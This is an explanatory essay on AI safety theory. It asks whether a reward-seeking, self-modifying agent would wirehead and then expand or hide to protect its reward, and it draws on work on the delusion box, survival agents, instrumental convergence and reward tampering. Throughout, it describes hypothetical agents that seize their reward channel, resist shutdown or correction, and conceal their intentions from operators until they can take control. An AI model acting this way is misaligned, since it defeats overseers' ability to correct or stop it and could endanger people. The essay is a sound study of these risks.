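# Whether a self-modifying agent would expand into space to protect its reward

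## The agent, its reward signal and the question

Reinforcement learning is a method of building programs that learn from a score. Such a program acts, receives a number in return, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total of those numbers over time as large as possible. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, have long worried that a capable program could take control of the machinery that produces the number and set the number itself. Its behaviour after that is less obvious. It might gather matter and energy without limit, out to other stars if it could, to make sure that nobody ever lowered its score. Or it might take the little it needs and leave everyone alone.

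### Reward and the path it travels

Researchers call the program an agent and everything outside it the environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes their interaction as a series of cycles in which the agent takes an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In chess, the action is a move, and the observation is the board after the opponent has replied. The reward is 0 on almost every move, +1 at the end of a won game and −1 at the end of a lost one. No one explains good play to the agent, and when it loses a forty-move game, the −1 doesn't show which move was the mistake. It needs many games to learn to favour the moves that tend to precede a win.

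An agent has to weigh near rewards against distant ones, as a chess player does when giving up a queen now may win the game later. Designers usually handle this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that there is no uniquely correct way to discount for a task with no fixed end. Someone therefore has to choose one, and the choice matters a good deal to whether an agent would launch a spacecraft whose benefits may be far in the future.

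The numbers that the agent receives make up its reward signal. In the mathematics they come from the environment, but in a real machine something has to produce them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game comes from a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with. The reward channel is the whole path, physical and software, by which the signal is produced and reaches the agent. For the chess program, it includes the routine that recognises checkmate and the memory cell that stores the result. Where a person does the grading, the channel includes that person, and the paper raises the concern that an agent would then have a reason to coerce or harm them.

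Wireheading is when an agent seizes its reward channel and sets the signal directly, without doing the task. The name goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire to the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pushing a bar. Hibbard (2013) compares this set-up with its machine counterpart in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. Some rats in such experiments pressed the bar until they died of hunger or thirst, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety.

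Wireheading differs from more ordinary ways of gaming a score. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office robot that earns reward for each mess it clears and so makes messes to clear. That robot exploits a badly chosen reward, but the channel that delivers the reward works as its builders intended. A wireheading robot writes a high number straight into its own memory, so its reward no longer depends on what it does in the office.

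Only some agents have a reason to do this. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make the register as large as possible, a few lines of code that increment it work better than playing chess. A robot with this goal is a reward-seeker, an agent whose final goal is the reward signal itself. The same code would only give a false count to a robot whose goal is to win games out in the world. Omohundro thought that stating goals in terms of the world removes the problem. A later forum post, *Superintelligence and wireheading*, expresses less confidence in this solution, because one component of such an agent might become far more capable than the rest and wirehead on its own.

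Training by reward shapes what an agent does, but the agent may end up with goals quite different from seeking reward. AISafety.info notes that some researchers, including proponents of shard theory, doubt that an AI would wirehead itself at all. Shard theorists hold that training builds up many separate values, each tied to particular situations. The question of expansion concerns the agents for which these doubts are wrong.

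### An agent that can rewrite itself

A self-modifying agent can change its own program, including the parts that compute reward and choose actions. Omohundro's lecture explains that such changes carry high stakes because a faster algorithm improves all the agent's later results, while a mistake that alters its goals makes them all worse, judged by the goals it has now. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. A competent agent would therefore study itself closely before changing anything, and would write its goals down explicitly so that later versions could not lose them.

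Omohundro also doubted that designers could prevent self-modification. They might use the operating system to block access to the agent's code, or give the agent an aversion to editing itself, but an intelligent agent with something to gain would look for a way around either measure. It could build a second program to do the modified computation, or run an editable layer on top of the code it cannot edit.

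A reward-seeking agent that can modify itself can change its own reward, since the register that stores the reward is just another piece of memory. It can also change every other part of itself. Once the reward is at its maximum, the agent no longer needs its skill at chess, which raises the question of whether it still needs the part that makes plans.

Theorists who want to reason exactly about reward maximisers often start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter devised. AIXI begins with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, drops the programs that conflict with its experience so far, trusts short programs more than long ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over its remaining life. Hutter's paper writes the rule in one line:

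$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, while *k* is the present cycle and *m* is the last one. *U* is a universal computer, *q* is a program for it, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of that program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The expression in square brackets is the total future reward. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which the agent picks the best action, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, picks the best next action, and so on until cycle *m*.

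According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the full calculation. Hutter reports that a simplified approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

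AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world, which bears directly on whether it would protect its reward. Every hypothesis it considers is a computable program, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can include AIXI's own workings. It can learn that certain events end its reward, but it cannot consider that its own computation is an object in the world that a hammer could break. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to turn the common criticisms of this limitation into theorems about a variant of AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The same problem arises when two such agents share a world. Each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is outside the class that either can consider, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. Theorists studying wireheading have therefore added parts to the model, such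 as the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs.

Hutter guessed that a robot with AIXI for a brain would probably not "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system, because an early death would leave its long-term reward small. He assumed that a wireheaded agent would neglect itself, as the rats did. But an agent that plans might set its signal to the maximum and then take great care of itself.

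### What almost any goal calls for

An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only as a means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of instrumental tendencies. They would improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from change, protect their measures of success from corruption, guard against harm to themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Even a chess-playing robot would have them. It would resist being switched off, because it could no longer play chess. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and would try to steal resources.

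The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, as Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it, there are some things whose attainment would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised for a wide range of final goals and situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

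- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of final goals from alteration, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better technology yields more from the same inputs;
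- resource acquisition, because matter and energy are what technology works on.

The agent needs no urge or appetite to do any of this. Bostrom remarks that people do not have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although doing so makes many quite different lives go better. In the same paper, he defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a highly intelligent agent could still care only about one number in a register.

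The convergence thesis is a claim about tendencies, and philosophers dispute it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applied decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires. This showed a bias towards preserving those desires and another towards choices that leave less to chance, but Gallow concluded that most of Bostrom's list does not follow. Bostrom also attaches conditions. The argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends into the future, and an agent without cheap technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may find that more resources are not worth acquiring.

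Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger readership. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12*, the book's eighth chapter treats both wireheading and "infrastructure profusion" as ways an AI's goal can go wrong. In infrastructure profusion, an AI turns most resources into equipment for its goal at humanity's expense. The dispute is over whether wireheading leads to infrastructure profusion.

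### Paperclips and a single number

The standard example of resource acquisition is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips are made of matter, so the agent can always use more of it. If a paperclip weighs one gram, each additional tonne of steel makes another million. Cars, cities and asteroids are all raw material. The agent would therefore want the whole accessible universe even if it had no enemies and no fear of the future.

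Suppose instead that a reward-seeker controls its own channel, which can carry at most +1 per step, and has set it to +1. Acquiring a second planet would not raise the reward above 1. More matter could help only by making the signal more likely to stay at 1 or by letting it stay there longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of such rewards has a present value of exactly 100 (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on), so an agent that already expects to collect 99.9 of that can gain at most 0.1 more.

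The agent may still want the remaining resources. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to think that a superintelligence without rivals would stop at some modest level of resources, enough to run its mind and perhaps a virtual reality. It could turn spare matter into backup systems and defences, and self-replicating spacecraft would make that matter easy to obtain. However, *Superintelligence 12* notes that long-term investment in infrastructure should be less valuable to an agent with a short time horizon or with goals that take few resources to fulfil. The paperclip case doesn't settle the disagreement, because its conclusion depends on a feature that the reward-seeker's goal may lack.

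### Expansion or withdrawal

According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI then simply stopped doing anything, but dangerous if a powerful AI acted to make sure that nobody could interrupt it. To avoid interruption, an agent could expand, taking ever more matter, energy and territory to strengthen its defences or remove potential threats. It could also withdraw, keeping a small stock of resources and moving out of others' reach, an idea raised in a 2013 forum exchange about an agent that leaves with its reward button. Either course could take the agent into space, where it would keep spreading to new star systems if it were expanding but stay in one quiet place if it were withdrawing.

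Which of the two a reward-seeker would choose depends on four things.

1. **What it values once it has control.** An agent that wants its signal at a fixed maximum has a goal with a ceiling. One that wants the largest number its memory can hold is closer to the paperclip maximiser, since more memory means more digits. A self-modifying agent might also edit its goals, and could end up caring about neither.

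2. **How far ahead it looks.** At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of a reward now, and a voyage that pays off after a million steps is worth practically nothing. An agent that does not discount gives the billionth year the same weight as tomorrow.

3. **What threatens it.** People with an off switch, rival agents, failing components and exploding stars are very different dangers. Distance helps against the off switch and does nothing for worn-out parts. A rival might call for weapons or for concealment, and an agent that seizes territory may provoke opposition that a hidden one would never meet.

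4. **What resources buy.** Let the hazard rate be the chance per year that something destroys the agent or its reward channel, or switches either off. If extra matter cuts a constant hazard rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the agent's expected lifetime rises from a thousand years to a million. If the remaining dangers are ones that matter cannot reduce, the next planet adds no time at all.

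## Why an agent that controls its reward wants to survive

An agent has reason to care about its hazard rate only if it has something to lose. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what a reward-seeking agent still has to lose once it controls its own reward signal. They considered an agent related to AIXI that could rewrite its inputs, in an environment that could rewrite the agent. They concluded that, under certain conditions, the agent acts exactly as if survival were its only goal.

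Their agent picks its actions by three rules:

$$a := \arg\max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha)$$

Here *h* is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, *ha* is that history with one more action, and *hao* adds the observation that follows. Under the first rule, the agent takes the action with the highest value. The second rule defines the value of an action as an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by the probability ρ the agent gives each one. The third defines the value of a history as its utility *u* at that step plus the value of the best next action. The horizon function *w* sets how much each future step counts, as a discount factor does elsewhere.

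Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in *u* and *w*. Their "reinforcement-learning agent" is the reward-seeker.

| Agent | Utility at a step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward at that step, from 0 to 1 | The next *m* steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half the one before |
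| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicts its next input correctly; otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(*h*), so the least expected histories score best | Only the step that lies *m* steps ahead |

The reward-seeker's window of *m* steps moves forward as it does. It never arrives at a last step after which nothing matters.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau define the delusion box as a function *d*: *O* → *O*, which takes an observation and returns an observation. The world outside the box, which they call the inner environment, produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ). The agent writes the code for *d* as part of its action at every step. At the start, *d* returns every observation unchanged.

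*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups the box with a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Both feed false input to a reward function without changing the function. This is even easier for a reward-seeker, because the reward is one of the things it observes. It programs the box to replace the observed reward with 1 and leave its other observations unchanged.

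Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 adds a threshold for when the agent would act. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at worst nothing when it doesn't, so trying is worth at least *P*. If it abstains, it gets *r̄* when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't, so abstaining is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*). Trying wins once

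$$P > P\bar r+(1-P),\quad\text{that is, once}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will switch to it by the time *P* passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. One that averages 0.9 has less to gain and may not switch until *P* reaches 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Any agent that averages less than 1 will eventually switch if exploration can make it sure enough that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can do this.

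They say the agent switches "no later than" this point because their assumptions favour abstaining: a failed attempt earns nothing, and honest work in a world without a box earns a perfect score. If honest work pays 0.5 in either kind of world, the agent should switch as soon as *P* passes 0.5.

The goal-seeker is much easier to persuade, since each step of delay halves the value of its goal. Suppose that actually reaching the goal takes ten actions, while three faked observations would satisfy it. The threshold for persuading it is then 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker also uses the box, to give itself a sequence so simple that it always predicts correctly. Only the knowledge-seeker does not use the box constantly, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the outside world.

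These results concern agents that value what they observe. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an agent that declines the box. It scores a point whenever its guess matches a hidden variable in its environment, and on each step there is a 1% chance that the environment departs from its usual cycle. The agent can work out in advance that blinding itself would make its guesses worse. Hibbard notes that the example doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents compute utility from observations alone.

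Aslanides (2016) demonstrated wireheading in a small simulation in *AIXIJS*. An approximate AIXI-type agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest integer the programming language handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the second tile is within six steps, then goes straight to it. After that it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same huge reward.

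Nothing in the demonstration can destroy this agent or repair its sensors, so it has no reason to guard anything. We can infer little from its idleness about how an agent facing those threats would behave.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

AIXI cannot treat its own workings as part of the world. Ring and Orseau moved their agent's code into the environment, where the agent and the environment can both change it. At each step the agent now sends out a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposed next version of itself. The environment sends back an observation and the code *c* that will actually run next. The value of an action becomes

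$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\big],\qquad h'=hao$$

The important change is in the last term. The original agent assumed it would take the best available action at the next step, whereas this one uses *c*(*h′*), the action that whatever code is then in place will take. If it foresees that a stupid program will replace it, it values the future according to what that program will achieve.

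In this model, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code the agent has, so thinking uses no energy and the hardware never wears out. The agent therefore dies only if its code is replaced by code that no longer pursues its utility.

Ring and Orseau then define the survival agent, which scores 1 at each step when its code is still the original code *c*₀ and 0 otherwise. Like the reward-seeker, it looks *m* steps ahead. Learning about the world helps it avoid danger, but in some environments it will stop exploring. In their example, action 1 is safe, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent for one step and then restore it. Once the agent assigns this pattern a high enough probability, it never tries action 0 again, so it would never find out if action 0 later became harmless.

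Statement 6 connects the two agents. It holds that the optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent, where "optimal" means that each already knows its true environment and has nothing to learn. The argument also needs two special conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run. One is the reward-seeker's original code. The other is a "simpleton" that takes the same action for ever, makes the box output 0 and keeps itself in place.
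- True information still reaches the agent. The box changes the reward, but the agent also sees what the inner environment sent, including what its reward would have been.

Since both agents weigh future steps in the same way, Ring and Orseau only have to show that they score each step alike. While the original code is in place, it sets the box to give a reward of 1, because a program that settled for less would not be optimal. When the original code is not in place, the simpleton is, and the reward is 0. So

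$$r_t=1\iff c_{t-1}=c_0$$

The reward is at its maximum exactly when the original code has survived. Apart from a one-step lag, the two agents give every possible future the same score, so the same plan is best for both. With the signal fixed at 1, a future's score depends only on how long the code stays in place.

Hutter guessed that a robot that hacked its own reward would die early, as the rats did. Ring and Orseau also compare the delusion box to drug use, but they point out that their agent can still reason and keeps its information about the world. The box overwrites only one number in the observation. The agent programs the box through a separate part of its action, so, unlike the rats, it can collect full reward and still use its ordinary actions to protect itself.

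### How much the argument proves

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and the reasoning behind them "arguments", to distinguish them from theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs, although they look formal. The reasoning for Statement 6 is tight as long as its conditions hold, but the extension to real machines is looser. Ring and Orseau say that real machines can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", but they don't define those circumstances.

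The equivalence between seeking reward and seeking survival depends on the condition that only two programs can run. It would fail if there were a third program that held the box at 1 and otherwise did nothing. If that program replaced the original, the survival agent would score 0 from then on, while the reward would stay at 1. A reward-seeker needs something to keep its signal high, but that may be much less than the whole agent. Orseau and Ring examine trades of this kind in a companion paper, including one that LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as a very high reward in return for losing the ability to act.

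The result also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI-type agents whose probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, and interpreted the shortfall as the chance of death. For example, if the probabilities add up to 0.9, the chance of death is 0.1. They proved that death in this sense is worth exactly as much to the agent as an endless run of zero rewards. An agent that knows its environment and earns rewards between 0 and 1 will therefore avoid an action that is certain to kill it if some alternative has positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it will take a fatal action whenever one is available.

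By the same arithmetic, an agent whose reward scale runs from −1 to 0 and that has fixed its reward at 0 would gain nothing by staying alive. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker gets 1 while its code lasts and 0 afterwards, so it has the strongest reason to survive that its scale allows.

An agent's reason to survive can outweigh a higher reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one action safely gives a reward of 1 per step. Another gives 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the first step has a weight of one half and each later step has half the weight of the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter are less sure that missing probability in AIXI's beliefs should count as death. They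 know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and they think it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance.

An agent that has to learn about its environment may not end up behaving like the optimal agent, although Ring and Orseau expected it to. Martin and colleagues proved that each time AIXI survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that its world is safe, and that its estimate of the danger on the path it is taking falls towards zero whatever the true danger is. Only its own death could correct an estimate that is too low, and it can't learn from that. It may still fear a cliff it has never jumped off, but a long-lived agent of this kind could grow careless about a risk it runs every day. The survival agent that learned to avoid action 0 could learn from being deleted because its environment restored it each time.

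More recent work supports the basic incentives without the two-program condition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if shutdown brings zero reward from then on, an optimal agent resists it whenever staying on is worth more than zero. It also proves that, under a stated assumption, rewiring the reward to its maximum beats every course of action without tampering. Together, these results imply that an agent has more to lose from being shut down after it has rewired its reward than before.

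None of these models includes the resources an agent needs to stay alive, so the claim that survival requires unlimited energy has to rest on other premises. In a 2012 follow-up, Orseau and Ring went as far as describing the agent as only a collection of bits inside the computation that runs its universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this version captures all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

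### Three ways to be safe

The goal-seeker loses more by using the box than the reward-seeker does. Its utility depends on its observations themselves, so it has no separate reward number to overwrite. To satisfy its goal with the box, it generally has to replace its real observations with false ones. For example, a robot whose goal is to see a tidy house would feed itself a picture of one, and it could then no longer see a fire in the real house.

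Ring and Orseau thought there were at least two likely outcomes. The agent might first look for a safe state and then use the box for as long as it needs, or it might ignore the box and pursue its goal in the world. If pursuing the goal that way were dangerous, it might go back to the box. They added that the agent could reach a safe state by, for example, hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment.

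The remark mentions both withdrawal and attack, years before people argued about which of them a wireheading AI would choose. But Ring and Orseau made it about the goal-seeker. Because that agent will be blind, it has to arrange its safety in advance. It also needs that safety only briefly, since it can reach its goal just once and faking three observations takes three steps. The reward-seeker can keep watch and respond to trouble as it comes, but the period over which it wants protection keeps moving forward. All three methods could protect it too, if they last.

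The prediction-seeker has a similar problem with blindness, since it must look at the world to stay alive and every look may bring a prediction error. The knowledge-seeker also wants to survive, but Ring and Orseau argue that it doesn't reduce to a survival agent, because keeping its code intact won't by itself give it anything new to learn. They describe the other three as "mere survival agents" in their closing discussion. This is a stronger claim about the goal-seeker than they make in their analysis, where they call its case "less clear".

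The model implies that the reward-seeker wants to survive. The model counts the steps on which the original code is in place, regardless of how the agent kept it there. Whether the agent would hide, fight or bargain depends on facts about the dangers, which the model doesn't specify.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a trained grizzly bear that, once grown, can take fish from its trainer's hands and no longer needs to do tricks. An AI that took its reward in the same way would expect its operators to notice and switch it off, and its computer would still need electricity and spare parts. It would therefore have reason to hide its intentions until it could take control of much of society, and perhaps to disempower or eliminate people. On this account, the agent wants to survive even before it tampers with anything, because it has to last until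 it can do so safely.

The answer can change with other dangers. Suppose an agent that hides has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of being rewritten. Attacking carries a 1% chance of immediate destruction but cuts the later risk to 1 in 100,000 per step. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead can expect about 952 steps with its code intact if it hides and about 985 if it attacks, so it attacks. An agent that looks only 100 steps ahead can expect about 99.5 if it hides and just under 99 if it attacks, so it hides.

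## Whether the wish for reward outlasts self-modification

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protects its code because losing the code would end its reward. An agent that can edit all of its own code could rewrite the part that makes it pursue reward. It might then have no reason to survive, and so no reason to expand or hide.

### From the button to the planner

The argument for this outcome comes from the same 2013 forum exchange as the idea of an agent that leaves with its reward button. Suppose people press a button whenever a robot writes a prime number on a blackboard, and the robot works out that it could press the button itself. One participant argued that the robot would then bypass the button. The button might rust and interrupt the current, so the robot would do better to hold the right voltage on the processor pin at the other end of the wire. Since the pin only sets some memory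 cells, the robot could set those directly instead.

Deeper in the robot's code, one stage uses some kind of clock to total the rewards over time. If the robot edits that stage, it can instantly give itself the same total as an eternity of rewards, so it no longer matters to the robot how long it lasts. The last stage compares plans by their totals. The participant expected the robot to rewrite this too and become something that "doesn't maximize anything any more", not even the length of its own existence.

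Another participant agreed that this could happen to an agent and called it the "abulia trap", after the medical term for a loss of will. An agent in the trap would give the same score to launching a spacecraft, staying put, and letting someone switch it off. It might still act, since a program has to pick something when its options tie, but it would have no reason to defend itself or gather anything. However, machines it launched before the change could carry on without it.

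The participant who named the trap doubted that every AI would turn out either friendly or unmotivated and harmless. A designer might stop an agent from wireheading without stopping its goals from becoming dangerous.

The chain also has a weak step, which is editing the total. Moving from the button to the memory cell leaves the goal as it was, because the signal is 1 either way and the cell is more reliable. But editing the total appeals only to an agent that wants its code to output a large total. An agent that wants the rewards themselves gets no more of them by miscounting. The participant who proposed the chain thought that people wrongly credit an AI with a feeling of "body integrity", which would make it care about the code in its own project folder more than about anything outside. Nothing physical marks where the reward machinery ends and the agent begins, but some code has to choose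 each edit beforehand, and that code already ranks outcomes in a particular way.

### Judging a rewrite by the present goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to protect their goals, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal protection as a common instrumental goal. Tomasik (2014) applies the same reasoning to wireheading and suggests that many agents will avoid it, either because they are too dumb to know how or because they can see that it would serve their current values badly. Tomasik calls this argument speculative.

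*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument for goal preservation holds. In the paper's model, an agent chooses an ordinary action at each step, along with either the policy or the utility function that it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. A utility function gives each history a score from 0 to 1. The agent can make any change at any time, so the model overstates what a real machine could do.

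They compared three ways in which an agent might value its future:

$$\text{hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

Here *t* is the present step, γ is the discount factor and *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*. The present utility function is *u*ₜ, and *u*ₖ₊₁ is the one the agent will have chosen by the end of step *k*. The label "ig" means the agent forecasts its future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions. The label "re" means it forecasts what the policy actually in place at each step will do.

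The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They prove that this replacement is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it achieves the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ).

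The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't realise that modifying itself would change how it acts. It is therefore indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is, and it might wreck its own circuits by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees the effects of the change. If it values winning at chess, it can see that a later self satisfied with any position would play badly, so it doesn't make the change.

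Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will only change itself into versions that act just as well, as judged by its original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, so it can't rule out a harmful change when two options tie. The stronger theorem still assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do.

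Everitt and colleagues don't settle what a hedonistic agent would do after modifying itself. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its false scores, and it might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down. They leave open the exact conditions for each case.

Whether the agent resists shutdown depends partly on how it scores the time afterward. Suppose its new function gives 1 to every step, including steps when the machine is off. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth 100 whether it runs or not, so it has nothing to protect. If steps after a shutdown count as 0 instead, being switched off after ten steps leaves it with about 9.6 rather than 100, so it would resist. It would also stop people from restoring its old utility function, because it scores the future with whatever function is in place at the time.

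Even a hedonistic rewrite need not lead to abulia. The agent in this model can replace its utility function but not the rule that adds up future utilities and compares plans. To become abulic, it would also have to replace that rule, and it has no reason to, because it already has the highest score the rule allows.

### Where a reward-seeker stops

A realistic agent can still wirehead. If its utility is the reward it receives, seizing the reward channel raises its utility according to its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem covers changes to the agent's utility function and doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins. A realistic reward-seeker would take the steps in the forum argument up to seizing the memory cell, but not the later ones.

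Suppose an agent has fixed its reward signal at 1 per step and uses a discount factor of 0.99. While it monitors the reward channel, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per step that something permanently breaks the channel. If it deletes its planning code, the chance rises to 1 in 100, and its expected discounted reward falls from about 99 to about 50. Rewriting the running total to read a trillion wouldn't make the deletion more attractive, because the agent uses its current code to forecast the rewards that will arrive, and without a planner that forecast is about 50.

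If the planner did nothing to keep the reward channel safe, the futures with and without it would have the same value, and the agent might well discard it. The agent might also replace itself with a much simpler system that could handle the dangers it expected. The planner is most useful against dangers the agent can't foresee in detail, such as people looking for a way to switch the agent off.

A realistic agent may also edit itself in ways that make it worse at protecting its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often make agents try unfamiliar actions so that they don't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Such exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may stop doing it. It could then miss a new danger.

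An agent could refuse to delete its planner without wanting the resources of a whole planet. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that even if superintelligent agents would value keeping their options open, it does not follow that they would cause an existential catastrophe to do so.

### A reward for becoming a simpleton

An agent that judges changes to itself by its present goal won't always keep its ability to plan. In their companion paper on self-modification and mortality, Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can read the agent's code but can't write to it. The environment offers the Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent is rewarded for turning itself into a program that no longer chooses its actions. Because the environment can read the code, it can tell whether the agent has accepted and reward it accordingly.

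A reward-seeker that earns 0.6 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, expects a discounted total of 60. The gambit offers it 1 per step forever, for a total of 100. If the offer might be false and a deceived simpleton would get nothing, the agent should accept when it is more than 60% sure that the offer is genuine. By accepting, it would give up all its future choices to serve its current goal.

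This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that an agent's changes to itself don't affect what it receives from the environment. The gambit rewards the agent for changing itself. The result also depends on how much reward the simpleton gets. In Ring and Orseau's survival argument, the reward is 0 once the agent becomes a simpleton, so the agent has good reason not to become one.

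An agent that already holds its reward signal at 1 has less reason to accept the gambit, since no offer can raise the signal further. It would accept only if it expected the simpleton's reward to be safer than its own.

### Tampering with the reward function or its input

In many systems, a program called the reward function calculates the reward from information about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering with this program, for example by editing its code to output a higher reward, from tampering with the information it receives, as an agent does with the delusion box.

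The paper illustrates the first problem with an agent on a small grid that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

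Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy while designing the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The remedy, which the paper calls current-reward-function optimisation, is for the agent to score every imagined future with the reward function it has at the moment of choosing. If *R*(*S*; Θ) is the reward for state *S* under a function with settings Θ, the change at step *k* is from

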